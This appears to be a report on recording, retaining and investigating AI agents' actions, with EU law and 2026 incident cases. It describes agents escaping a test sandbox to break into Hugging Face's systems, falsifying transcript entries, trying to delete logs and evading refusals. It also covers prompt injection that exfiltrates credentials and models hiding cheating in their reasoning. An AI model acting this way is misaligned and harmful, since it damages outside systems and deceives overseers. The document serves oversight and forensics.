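| Ask an outsider | Give someone from another company the records and public keys for ten random actions | For all ten, they can name the person, the grants, the rule and the outcome within a day, without help from the operating team |

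The deletion test should also include an order placed directly with the supplier, using a test account. The next daily comparison has to report it.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) adds a way to test the records. Testers create actions that the system allows, refuses, postpones or sends for approval, then confirm that each one produced a complete record with a valid signature. Many systems log successful actions more carefully than refusals, but an investigator may need records of both.

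The testers should keep their own list of every request and answer, as Shaw did, because they can't tell from the log alone which entries are missing. They should also break the system on purpose, for instance by letting the database confirm writes too early, and check that the test then fails, since a test that has never failed may not be able to detect anything.

Every test should also include legitimate actions. A server that refuses everything would stop all replays and enforce every cancellation, but it would also block legitimate actions, and the depot would run out of brake pads. In the revocation test, for example, the agent's actions before the cancellation must succeed. Surapani and colleagues note that studies almost always leave out wrongful refusals.

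Finally, the number of repetitions matters. If the system passes 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But Shaw warns that thousands of requests during one crash aren't independent, so it's fairer to count crashes. Five crashes without a lost record are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%, at the 95% confidence level. To bring that below 5%, the company would have to crash the server 59 times without losing a record, which a script could do overnight.

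## Deciding what to record and who may see it

Suppose an investigator visits the depot company six weeks after the buying agent ordered brake pads that nobody needed. The investigator can use a tamper-evident log to check that nobody has changed the record of the order, but the record is little help if it contains only a time, a supplier and an amount. The company has to decide beforehand what to record, because it can't later recover a catalogue page that the agent read but nobody saved.

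### From questions to fields

The investigator will want to know what happened, in what order, which agent did it, on whose authority, under which policy, what the agent had read and what changed. The table has fields for these questions, filled in for two requests in Lyon. The server allowed the order for €560 and refused the one for €900.

| Question | Field | Allowed order | Refused order |
|---|---|---|---|
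| What happened? | Attempt identifier | L-7f31 | L-81c9 |
| | Tool and version | Supplier ordering tool 3.2 | Same |
| | Exact request | 40 sets of part BP-20 at €14 | 60 sets of part BP-31 at €15 |
| In what order? | Record number | 531,204 | 538,710 |
| | Time requested | 14:10:03.120 | 14:20:11.402 |
| | Time decided | 14:10:03.124 | 14:20:11.405 |
| | Time sent | 14:10:03.131 | Not sent |
| | Time of the supplier's reply | 14:10:03.870 | None |
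| Which agent? | Agent and running copy | Buying agent, copy 17 | Same |
| | Model version and settings | Version of 14 October 2026, temperature 0.2 | Same |
| | Agent software and standing instructions | Version 8.4, instructions with hash 5be0 | Same |
| On whose authority? | Person | Manager 2206 | Same |
| | Delegation chain | Grant G-91 (€2,000), then grant G-94 (€600) | Same |
| Under which policy? | Rules and revocation list | Rules 212, list 6,640 | Rules 212, list 6,700 |
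| | Decision and reason | Allowed, all checks passed | Refused, above the limit in G-94 |
| What had the agent read? | Sources, with hashes and trust labels | Manager's request (trusted), stock level (trusted), catalogue page (untrusted) | Same, plus a second catalogue page (untrusted) |
| What changed? | Outcome | Accepted, supplier's order 88213 | Nothing |
| | Depot's budget before and after | €1,400, then €840 | €840, then €840 |

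The server adds the previous entry's hash and its own signature, and the central log adds an arrival time. The texts the agent read are too long for a 2 KB record, so the company stores them separately and the record contains only their hashes.

Record numbers give the order of events within Lyon, but not between Lyon and Turin. Timestamps may not give that order either, because the two servers' clocks may differ by a few seconds. When an agent in Turin acts on a message from Lyon, the Turin record should therefore include the message's identifier.

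Recording the policy version is useful only if the company also keeps the old rules. If an administrator lowered the limit on Tuesday, an auditor who applied Tuesday's rules to Monday's order could wrongly find a violation. The company also needs to record the same fields for refused requests as for allowed ones, because an attempt to exceed a limit may be the earliest sign that someone has hijacked an agent.

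Surapani and colleagues distinguish the path of authority from the path of information. In the table, the delegation chain shows how permission passed from the manager to the buying agent, and the list of sources shows where the agent's information came from. An investigator needs both, because an order can be properly authorized and still result from a planted instruction.

The 28% figure from the 2026 industry survey suggests that many organisations can't reliably fill in the field that identifies the person. The figure is best read as a rough indication, because Surapani and colleagues used industry reports only for statistics that had no peer-reviewed alternative.

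### Why actions alone don't explain an incident

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks an agent to summarise recent bug reports and update a project's documentation. One report contains hidden instructions to read a file of cloud passwords, send it to an outside address and delete the project's history. The agent has all the developer's permissions, so every step succeeds, and the log contains only tool calls that look legitimate. An investigator could see from that log what the agent did, but would need the text of the bug report to find out why.

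Different faults can also produce the same action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts investigation methods from fields such as aviation. It divides causes into system factors (such as training or standing instructions), contextual factors (such as an unclear task or a malicious web page) and cognitive errors. "Cognitive errors" are visible faults in an agent's behaviour, and the term doesn't assume that the agent thinks like a person.

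Their four types of cognitive error could all lead a depot's agent to order 400 sets of pads instead of 40:

- Observation: the agent overlooks a delivery that is already on its way.
- Understanding: it takes a box of ten sets for a single set.
- Decision-making: it puts a bulk discount ahead of the manager's request.
- Action execution: it plans to order 40 and enters 400.

The company would fix each of these differently, but the order itself would look the same every time.

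Ezell and colleagues recommend putting some information in every incident report and keeping more sensitive material for investigators who ask for it.

| Information | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts without private data | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and all other components, including its reasoning |
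| The AI system | Exact version, settings that aren't sensitive, links to public documentation | Training and design documents, a log of changes, secure access to the system |
| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, access requirements, data collected about users | Attempted calls, replies, errors, how the agent got access, the tool's state before, during and after |

The log of changes matters because investigators can't tell from a version's name what changed in it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI later suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. Investigators may also need to rerun the same version with the same settings, which is impossible if nobody recorded the settings or the vendor has withdrawn the model.

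Ezell and colleagues apply their method to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. A malicious email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without any action by the user. They couldn't determine from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Copilot's defences.

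That example supports recording more than actions, but Ezell and colleagues didn't test the list by comparing investigations that had all this information with investigations that lacked it. A 2026 review, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, still describes incident analysis in AI safety as being at an early stage, and points out that collecting information doesn't reduce risk by itself. The depot company should treat the list as a sensible starting point and add any fields that its own test investigations need.

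### Recording the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text can contain assumptions, plans and rejected alternatives that don't appear in any tool call. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. At the depot, a line such as "the catalogue recommends holding a reserve" would lead an investigator directly to the planted text.

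An agent's written reasoning doesn't prove why it acted. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. Training can make this worse. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour. The absence of a bad plan in the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

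An investigator should use the agent's reasoning to form an explanation and then test it. They could run the depot's request 50 times with the catalogue text and 50 times without it, in a copy of the system that can't place real orders. If the agent ordered extra pads in 45 runs with the text and two without it, the text probably influenced the order, even if the agent gave a different reason.

The depot company should store the reasoning separately from the action record and label it as text that the model produced. If the vendor supplies only a summary, the company should note that in the label. The server should never use the reasoning as evidence that an action took place, because a model can write that it checked the stock level when it didn't.

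### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act places duties on providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service under their own name, while deployers use one in their work. The main logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current wording of every article in this table except the last.

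| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 21 | Provider | Give a competent authority access to those logs after a reasoned request |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks and suspend use if necessary, and report serious incidents immediately to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities |
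| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority and investigate them |

Other EU or national laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month periods. Articles 12 to 26 don't apply yet. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delays in technical standards and national supervision as reasons.

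Systems already in use on those dates have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

The date for Article 73 is less clear because the postponement doesn't mention it. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the reporting duty probably has no practical effect before then. Once it does, a provider can send an incomplete report first and a full one later, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

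The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the general rules for AI systems and models cover them, and that the extra duties apply only if an agent counts as high-risk. An agent that orders brake pads probably doesn't. Using the same agent to evaluate the depot company's managers would be one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. The company could then also take on the provider's duties, because it would have made a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its purpose.

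Vendors may find it hard to avoid the high-risk category by adding a line to their terms of service. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system marketed for almost any purpose counts as high-risk unless the vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses. The guidelines won't be binding even when they are final.

The Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system (Article 12), but it doesn't require a central gateway. Only certain biometric identification systems have to log specific fields, including the start and end of each use and the people who checked the result. Other systems could comply by keeping records at the depots, at a gateway or in a mix of the two.

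The design still affects who has to keep the logs, because the retention duties cover only logs under a company's control. If the agent runs entirely on a vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the only full record. The depot company should therefore get a contractual right to copies before it relies on such an agent.

### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) define this as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during and after its work. They ask developers to build logs of inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, and deployers to protect those logs and monitor them for signs of trouble. Where several agents work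 together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the agents' records consistent.

Bengio and colleagues also say that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. That standard goes further than Article 12, which requires automatic recording but doesn't mention tamper evidence. A company could meet the article's wording with a log that its own administrators can secretly edit.

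Official work on identity supports recording both the agent and the person. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, as Bengio and colleagues quote it, calls for identity management that tracks each agent's behaviour and establishes who is accountable for it. In the United States, NIST started an initiative on agent standards in 2026. Its cybersecurity centre argues that organisations must understand how identification, authentication and authorization apply to agents to get the full benefit of using them.

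Some agents exist for only one task, and software may create or copy them very quickly. The sample record therefore identifies the running copy as well as the type of agent. If the record listed only "buying agent", an investigator couldn't tell the hijacked copy from 16 others that worked normally.

### Deleting private data from a permanent log

As well as agents' actions, the depot's records show when each manager works, and refund records contain customers' names and addresses. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to erase their data, with exceptions such as when the law requires the company to keep it. Erasing text from a hash chain makes the chain fail its check, so the company has to plan for deletion before it writes the first entry.

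*aiAuthZ* puts only a hash of the private text in the chain, so the company can delete the text without breaking the chain. But after deletion, an investigator can no longer find out what the agent read. If the company kept only hashes, its records would be useless for explaining incidents.

A plain hash can also reveal the data. There are about 200 million possible French mobile numbers, and one graphics card can compute more than a billion SHA-256 hashes a second. Anyone with the log could find the matching number in less than a second by trying them all. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to each item before hashing it, and storing that value with the text. Once it deletes both, recovering the item by guessing is no longer practical.

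Encryption makes it easier to erase a customer's data when it appears in many records and backups. The company encrypts each customer's data with a separate key and puts only the hash of the encrypted data in the chain. To erase the data, it destroys the key. All copies become unreadable at once, and the chain still passes its check. This works only if the company destroys every copy of the key, including those in backups, and the customer's name doesn't appear unencrypted elsewhere, for example in the model's reasoning.

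The company can also hash each field separately, adding a different random value to each, and then hash the list of results to get the entry's hash. If an investigator needs the amount and the delegation chain but not the customer's address, the company supplies the first two fields with their random values, and only the hash of the address. The investigator can then recompute the entry's hash to confirm that the company removed the address but didn't change the rest.

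### How long to keep the records

Six months of the depot company's action records take up about 15.8 TB. If the company also keeps the texts and reasoning behind each action, and these average 20 KB per action, they add 864 GB a day, or about 158 TB in six months. The longer the company keeps this material, the more private data an intruder could steal.

Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for an initial period, with extensions for investigations that need more time and longer periods for riskier work. They cite Anthropic's May 2025 policy as a model. Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. The depot company therefore can't count on a vendor having a copy when an investigator arrives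 after six weeks.

These periods would suit the depots:

| Material | How long to keep it |
|---|---|
| Action records | Six months, or longer where accounting law requires it |
| Texts and reasoning for routine actions | 30 days |
| Texts and reasoning for orders, payments and refunds | Six months |
| Everything connected with a suspected incident | Until the investigation and any dispute are over |
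| Signed log heads, which contain no private text | Indefinitely |

If orders, payments and refunds make up 1% of actions, storing their texts and reasoning for six months takes only about 1.6 TB. If a system became high-risk under the AI Act, the company might also have to keep the texts of other actions for at least six months, because the Act sets that minimum for automatically generated logs.

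### Access without the operator's permission

Different people need different parts of the record. A depot manager should be able to see what agents did on their behalf. Bengio and colleagues describe an OpenAI proposal for a list of actions that users can check. Engineers can usually find faults without seeing customers' names. An investigator may need the full text, but only for the incident they are investigating. The system should log every access to the records, because the people who read them can misuse them.

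An oversight body can't oversee an operator properly if the operator decides what information it receives. The amended AI Act gives the EU's AI Office powers over this where one company provides both an agent and its underlying model. The office can demand access and explanations, order the company to keep data, inspect its premises and copy records. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. These powers wouldn't cover the depot company if it only used another firm's agent. Even where they apply, the office can't recover data that a company has already deleted by ordering the company to produce it.

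The depot company could instead encrypt copies of the records with a public key and deposit them with an outside storage firm every hour. It would split the matching private key into three shares, held by the company, its auditor and its insurer. Opening the records would take any two shares, so the auditor and insurer could do it together without the company's consent. The storage firm would hold no share and couldn't read them. Written rules should specify when the auditor and insurer may open the records and how to apply deletion requests to the deposited copies.

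A dishonest company could deposit meaningless data, and nobody would notice until an incident. The auditor and insurer should therefore open a few randomly chosen records each month and check them against the log heads that witnesses have countersigned.

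## Reconstructing an incident

An investigator with access to the records still has to turn them into an account of what happened. The work has eight steps, though a later step often sends investigators back to an earlier one:

1. Preserve the records before anyone repairs or deletes anything.
2. Set the scope, meaning the questions, dates, systems and agents to cover.
3. Put the events in order.
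4. Attribute each action to an agent, and the agent to a model, an organisation and a person.
5. Match the records with those of other organisations.
6. Estimate how much is missing.
7. Test whether anyone has changed the records.
8. State how much confidence each conclusion deserves.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that agents reached the internet anyway and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, looking for help with their test tasks.

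Three investigations followed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave the first results on 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack with OpenAI. OpenAI published its report on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They estimate that about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

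| Investigation | Main evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 logged actions | At first it couldn't tell whose agents they were |
| OpenAI | The agents' transcripts, its own alerts, and files from servers and an outside account | It was investigating itself |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | They had six days on site, and OpenAI supplied the data |

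### Preserving records and setting the scope

Repairing a compromised system usually destroys evidence, so responders should copy the evidence first. On 4 July, agents overloaded Artifactory, a server from which OpenAI's agents could install software packages. OpenAI took it offline the next day and preserved its storage. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI also deleted the agents' messages. The deletion doesn't harm an investigation if the preserved copy includes those messages.

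Two weeks later, OpenAI found files that its agents had stored in an account on an outside service. It preserved the files and removed them from public view. They turned out to contain the credentials that connected its case with Hugging Face's.

Investigators can also use the model itself as evidence. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, which was a sensible precaution. But Wijk and colleagues then couldn't query the model, so they couldn't test whether a suspect message had made a difference by rerunning a task with and without it. It would be better to keep one copy that investigators can run in strict isolation.

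OpenAI set the dates for the METR investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The questions covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the effect of the test. The scope left out the agents' earlier use of message boards, their later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

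Excluding the response from the outside investigation left a serious gap. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' network activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. A second alert on 5 July led to repairs, but the tests resumed on 7 July, and the attack followed. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The outside investigators had no mandate to examine why they didn't, so the explanation comes from the company whose decisions are in question. An oversight body should insist that the investigation cover the response.

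Investigators also have to decide what counts as one event. Of the 1.2 million message-board entries, almost 1.05 million were fragments of about 5,900 files. The board held a little over 70,000 messages and files, so reporting 1.2 million messages would have overstated the total by a factor of about 17.

### Putting the events in order

OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't restore the timestamps with the time and computing power available, so Wijk and colleagues reconstructed them.

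They looked for moments when an agent had obtained the real time, for instance by checking its computer's date, and spaced the steps between two such moments evenly. Suppose an agent obtained a time of 14:00 and, ten steps later, 14:20. They would allot two minutes to each step and place the third at 14:06. If the first step actually took 15 minutes and the other nine shared the remaining five equally, the third happened at about 14:16, ten minutes later than estimated.

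To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbours and compared the two. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The tests also came disproportionately from stretches with many known times, where estimates are easiest. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 further actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

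This is accurate enough to show which day a project began, but not which of two agents acted first within the same minute. For that, it's safer to use the messages themselves. If one agent replied to another, the reply came second, even if its reconstructed time is earlier.

Timelines from different organisations need the same care. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of 17,613 logged actions, begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July in a third party's sandbox. OpenAI's table of events lists agents first running code in an outside customer's sandbox, probably the same one, at 08:30 UTC that day. One company may have counted attempts and the other only successes, or one of the times may be wrong. An investigator has to find out why the times differ before merging the two lists.

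### Attributing the actions

On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that autonomous agents had attacked it, but not which model they used or who ran them. The agents had also used leaked credentials that belonged to Hugging Face's users, so an investigator who looked only at account names would have blamed those users.

OpenAI knew the agents were its own but couldn't easily tell them apart, because until early July many of its research workloads shared one credential for Artifactory. A log entry under that credential shows that one of those workloads made the request, but not which one.

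OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but for messages from 8 July onwards, Wijk and colleagues still had to find each author by searching the transcripts for the action that wrote the message. These transcripts were often millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word). If every agent had had a separate credential, they could simply have looked up the author.

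The investigators also had to interpret names the agents had given themselves. They first thought one name referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it belonged to an agent. Nineteen agents began signing some of their messages with their own keys on 13 July. Valid signatures can show that several messages came from the same key, but the agents had signed only 429 messages by the end of that day, well under 1% of the total.

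### Matching records between organisations

For several days, neither company knew that the other had half of the evidence. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents again. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and contacted Hugging Face again.

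OpenAI describes three matches with Hugging Face's evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken the same ones. It had also found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside account where OpenAI's agents had stored files.

Two unrelated thieves can steal the same credential, so the credential match didn't rule out a second attacker. The match on the name of a company's internal server is much stronger evidence of a single attacker. It is very unlikely that all three matched by coincidence.

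Companies in this position can look for matching credentials by exchanging hashes instead of the live credentials. Unlike a phone number, a long random credential is impractical to recover from its hash by guessing.

People outside both companies may also hold matching records. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes how independent researchers reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of code from links the agents had left on a public web service. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings, but it hadn't known about the list of links, which had been online for over two months. The discovery taught Hugging Face little about the attack, but it lets outsiders check part of the two companies' accounts against evidence that neither company supplied.

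### Estimating what is missing

OpenAI first gave the METR investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, Wijk and colleagues randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the action that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of them. OpenAI found six of the 15 in a more thorough search, then repeated the exercise with about 300 such messages and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

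The transcripts picked for looking suspicious had therefore missed most of the attack. OpenAI then used a much simpler rule, selecting any test run in the period that mentioned the main message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more, but couldn't trace the last one.

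| What the new sample measures | Traced | Investigators' estimate | Range compatible with the sample, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the author is in the set | 99 of 100 | Well over 95% | 94.6% to almost 100% |
| Whether the exact action is in the set | 93 of 100 | A bit over 90% | 86% to 97% |

The estimates are reasonable, but the ranges are wide because the sample is small. If the transcripts lacked the action behind 7% of the board's roughly 63,000 ordinary messages, about 4,400 messages would be affected. As a cross-check, the investigators separately estimated that 3% to 4% of activity had vanished when agents' environments restarted. This is consistent with the higher 7% figure because some transcripts also ended too early.

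A sample from the board can't reveal actions that left no message there. The agents also communicated in other places, although OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of their unsanctioned messages on Artifactory. Investigators could test how complete OpenAI's transcripts are by sampling 100 of the 17,613 actions logged by Hugging Face, the victim, and looking for them in the transcripts. The depot company could do the same with 100 of a supplier's orders.

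### Testing integrity

The message board was improvised, and there was no independent evidence of its earlier contents. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the server. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tried to edit or delete messages, but found no attempt that succeeded. They think it unlikely that agents changed the copy in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

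Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all small and obvious, in at least 96 of the transcripts. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts at falsification it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two statements may refer to different logs, but the reports don't make clear whether they do.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. They couldn't check this directly, because they had no access of their own to OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. The best available test is again to compare the transcripts with records that someone else keeps, such as Hugging Face's log, which stays the same if an agent writes a false entry in its own transcript or an employee deletes an entry from it.

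### Using AI to read the logs

Both sides used AI to read the evidence. Hugging Face ran AI agents over more than 17,000 logged events to build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. It doesn't give an error rate, so it isn't clear how often the agents mistook decoys for real damage or real damage for decoys.

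Hugging Face's first attempt failed because commercial models refused to process the attack commands. Their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them a version of its model without those filters. A company should therefore choose and test a model for this work before an incident.

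The METR investigators could hardly have reviewed the 1,300 transcripts without AI. If each contained two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading eight hours a day would need around 65 working years. The investigators used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The depot company couldn't justify spending that much to investigate an unwanted order of brake pads, so it would first have to narrow the scope of its investigation.

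They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over the whole set of transcripts twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, and had other AI agents summarise the results. This produced well over a thousand pages, and they didn't have time to read all of it. They call the analysis "often-unreliable" and give examples:

- One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time.
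- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
- A summary of a plainly deceptive action failed to make clear that it was deceptive. When a second agent reviewed the case, it suggested that the first had made the action sound too serious.
- An early search for deception missed the false entries in the transcripts, which a later, more specific search found.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis but doubt they would have detected any. Using a model from another developer would have avoided this conflict of interest, but not the ordinary mistakes.

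An investigator can measure such mistakes by planting known events in a copy of the logs. If the AI finds 40 of 50 planted events, it probably misses about a fifth of similar real ones. The AI should also cite record numbers for every claim in its summary, so that a person can check a random sample against the originals. Checking only the most striking claims would give little evidence about the rest.

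### Stating confidence

An incident report should state its confidence in each claim separately, because the same evidence can be enough to answer one question but not another. The ratings in this table are inferences from the published reports.

| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Three matches between the companies, plus the transcripts | Very high |
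| About 700 agents took part | An AI classifier applied to a nearly complete set of transcripts | High for "hundreds", moderate for the exact number |
| A given action happened at a given minute | Reconstructed times | Moderate, and low where few known times are nearby |
| Nobody altered the message board before OpenAI copied it | The investigators found no successful attempt | Moderate |
| OpenAI's staff had no good reason to stop the tests in June | OpenAI's own account | Low |

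OpenAI could redact non-public information from the METR report. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits. They stand by their findings, but say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting decisions. An oversight body with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this, because it would not need an invitation.

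### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, another OpenAI agent got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. The times are Australian.

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
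| 19 June, 4 to 5 am | An agent researching medical spending gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident by this date, after a review of old runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the site had a vulnerability | 88 |

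The delay was 83 days in both Australian time and UTC, though it is usually given as 84, as in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The figure of 84 comes from the prime minister's dates, 18 June and 10 September, which mix time zones. The first date is correct only in time zones well behind Australia's, such as UTC, but in UTC OpenAI's email arrived on 9 September. The error is harmless here, but a one-day error could matter if the law set a deadline for reporting.

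How the agent got access was also disputed. On 23 September, the prime minister said that the agent had found a way around repeated refusals and reached non-public files. Two days later, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived copies of the site's code sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no login, so the agent might have just followed the site's directions. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the activity logs, so outsiders could not check what the agent had done.

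The evidence released since then is mostly correspondence. OpenAI's security team wrote in its email that the model had run commands on the server, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. Together with the agency's confirmation of a vulnerability, this makes it hard to believe that the agent only read public pages. The guest entrance could still explain why it needed no password. The team also wrote that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered to provide supporting evidence. The activity logs still appear to be unpublished, so the public can't check OpenAI's account of what the agent didn't do.

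OpenAI found the incident only because it still had records from June. If it had deleted them after 30 days, as this report suggested earlier for the texts behind the depots' routine actions, the evidence would have been gone by mid-July. The depot company should therefore keep the texts longer whenever an agent contacts an outside system, even just to read from it.

### What other records would have added

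We can only infer what each main kind of record would have contributed in these two cases, because the published accounts don't describe such records.

| Record | Hugging Face intrusion | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Local record, kept by a separate recorder beside each agent | The exact time and author of each action, provided copies left the machine before agents could reach them | Each request and reply, including any refusals |
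| Gateway log, with a separate credential for each agent | The author of each message, without a search | The time and destination of each request, and perhaps an alert in June |
| Outside witness, countersigning log heads | Proof of whether anyone changed the earlier records before OpenAI copied them | Proof that neither side had edited its log before the dispute began |

Artifactory was a kind of gateway, since agents had to go through it to get software packages. Once agents controlled it, they could have changed any log on the same server. A gateway log would have been reliable evidence only if the server had sent its entries elsewhere as it recorded them. A witness would have helped show whether the log was intact, but not what the agents did.

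In the Medicare case, OpenAI must have had some local record, or its review couldn't have found the incident. Publishing that record, or letting an independent investigator compare it with the agency's server log, would probably settle most of the dispute. If such records were deposited with an outside firm, an investigator could make that comparison without either side's consent.

OpenAI sent its email 29 days after documenting the incident, and none of these records would have shortened that delay. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI wanted to finish investigating first, and that it now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The email then went unread for a day and a half in an inbox meant for tips from the public, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. The depot company and its suppliers should exchange the names and phone numbers of people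 who can act on a warning, and agree to send a first warning within a day, even if they have only a time, an account name and a suspicion.
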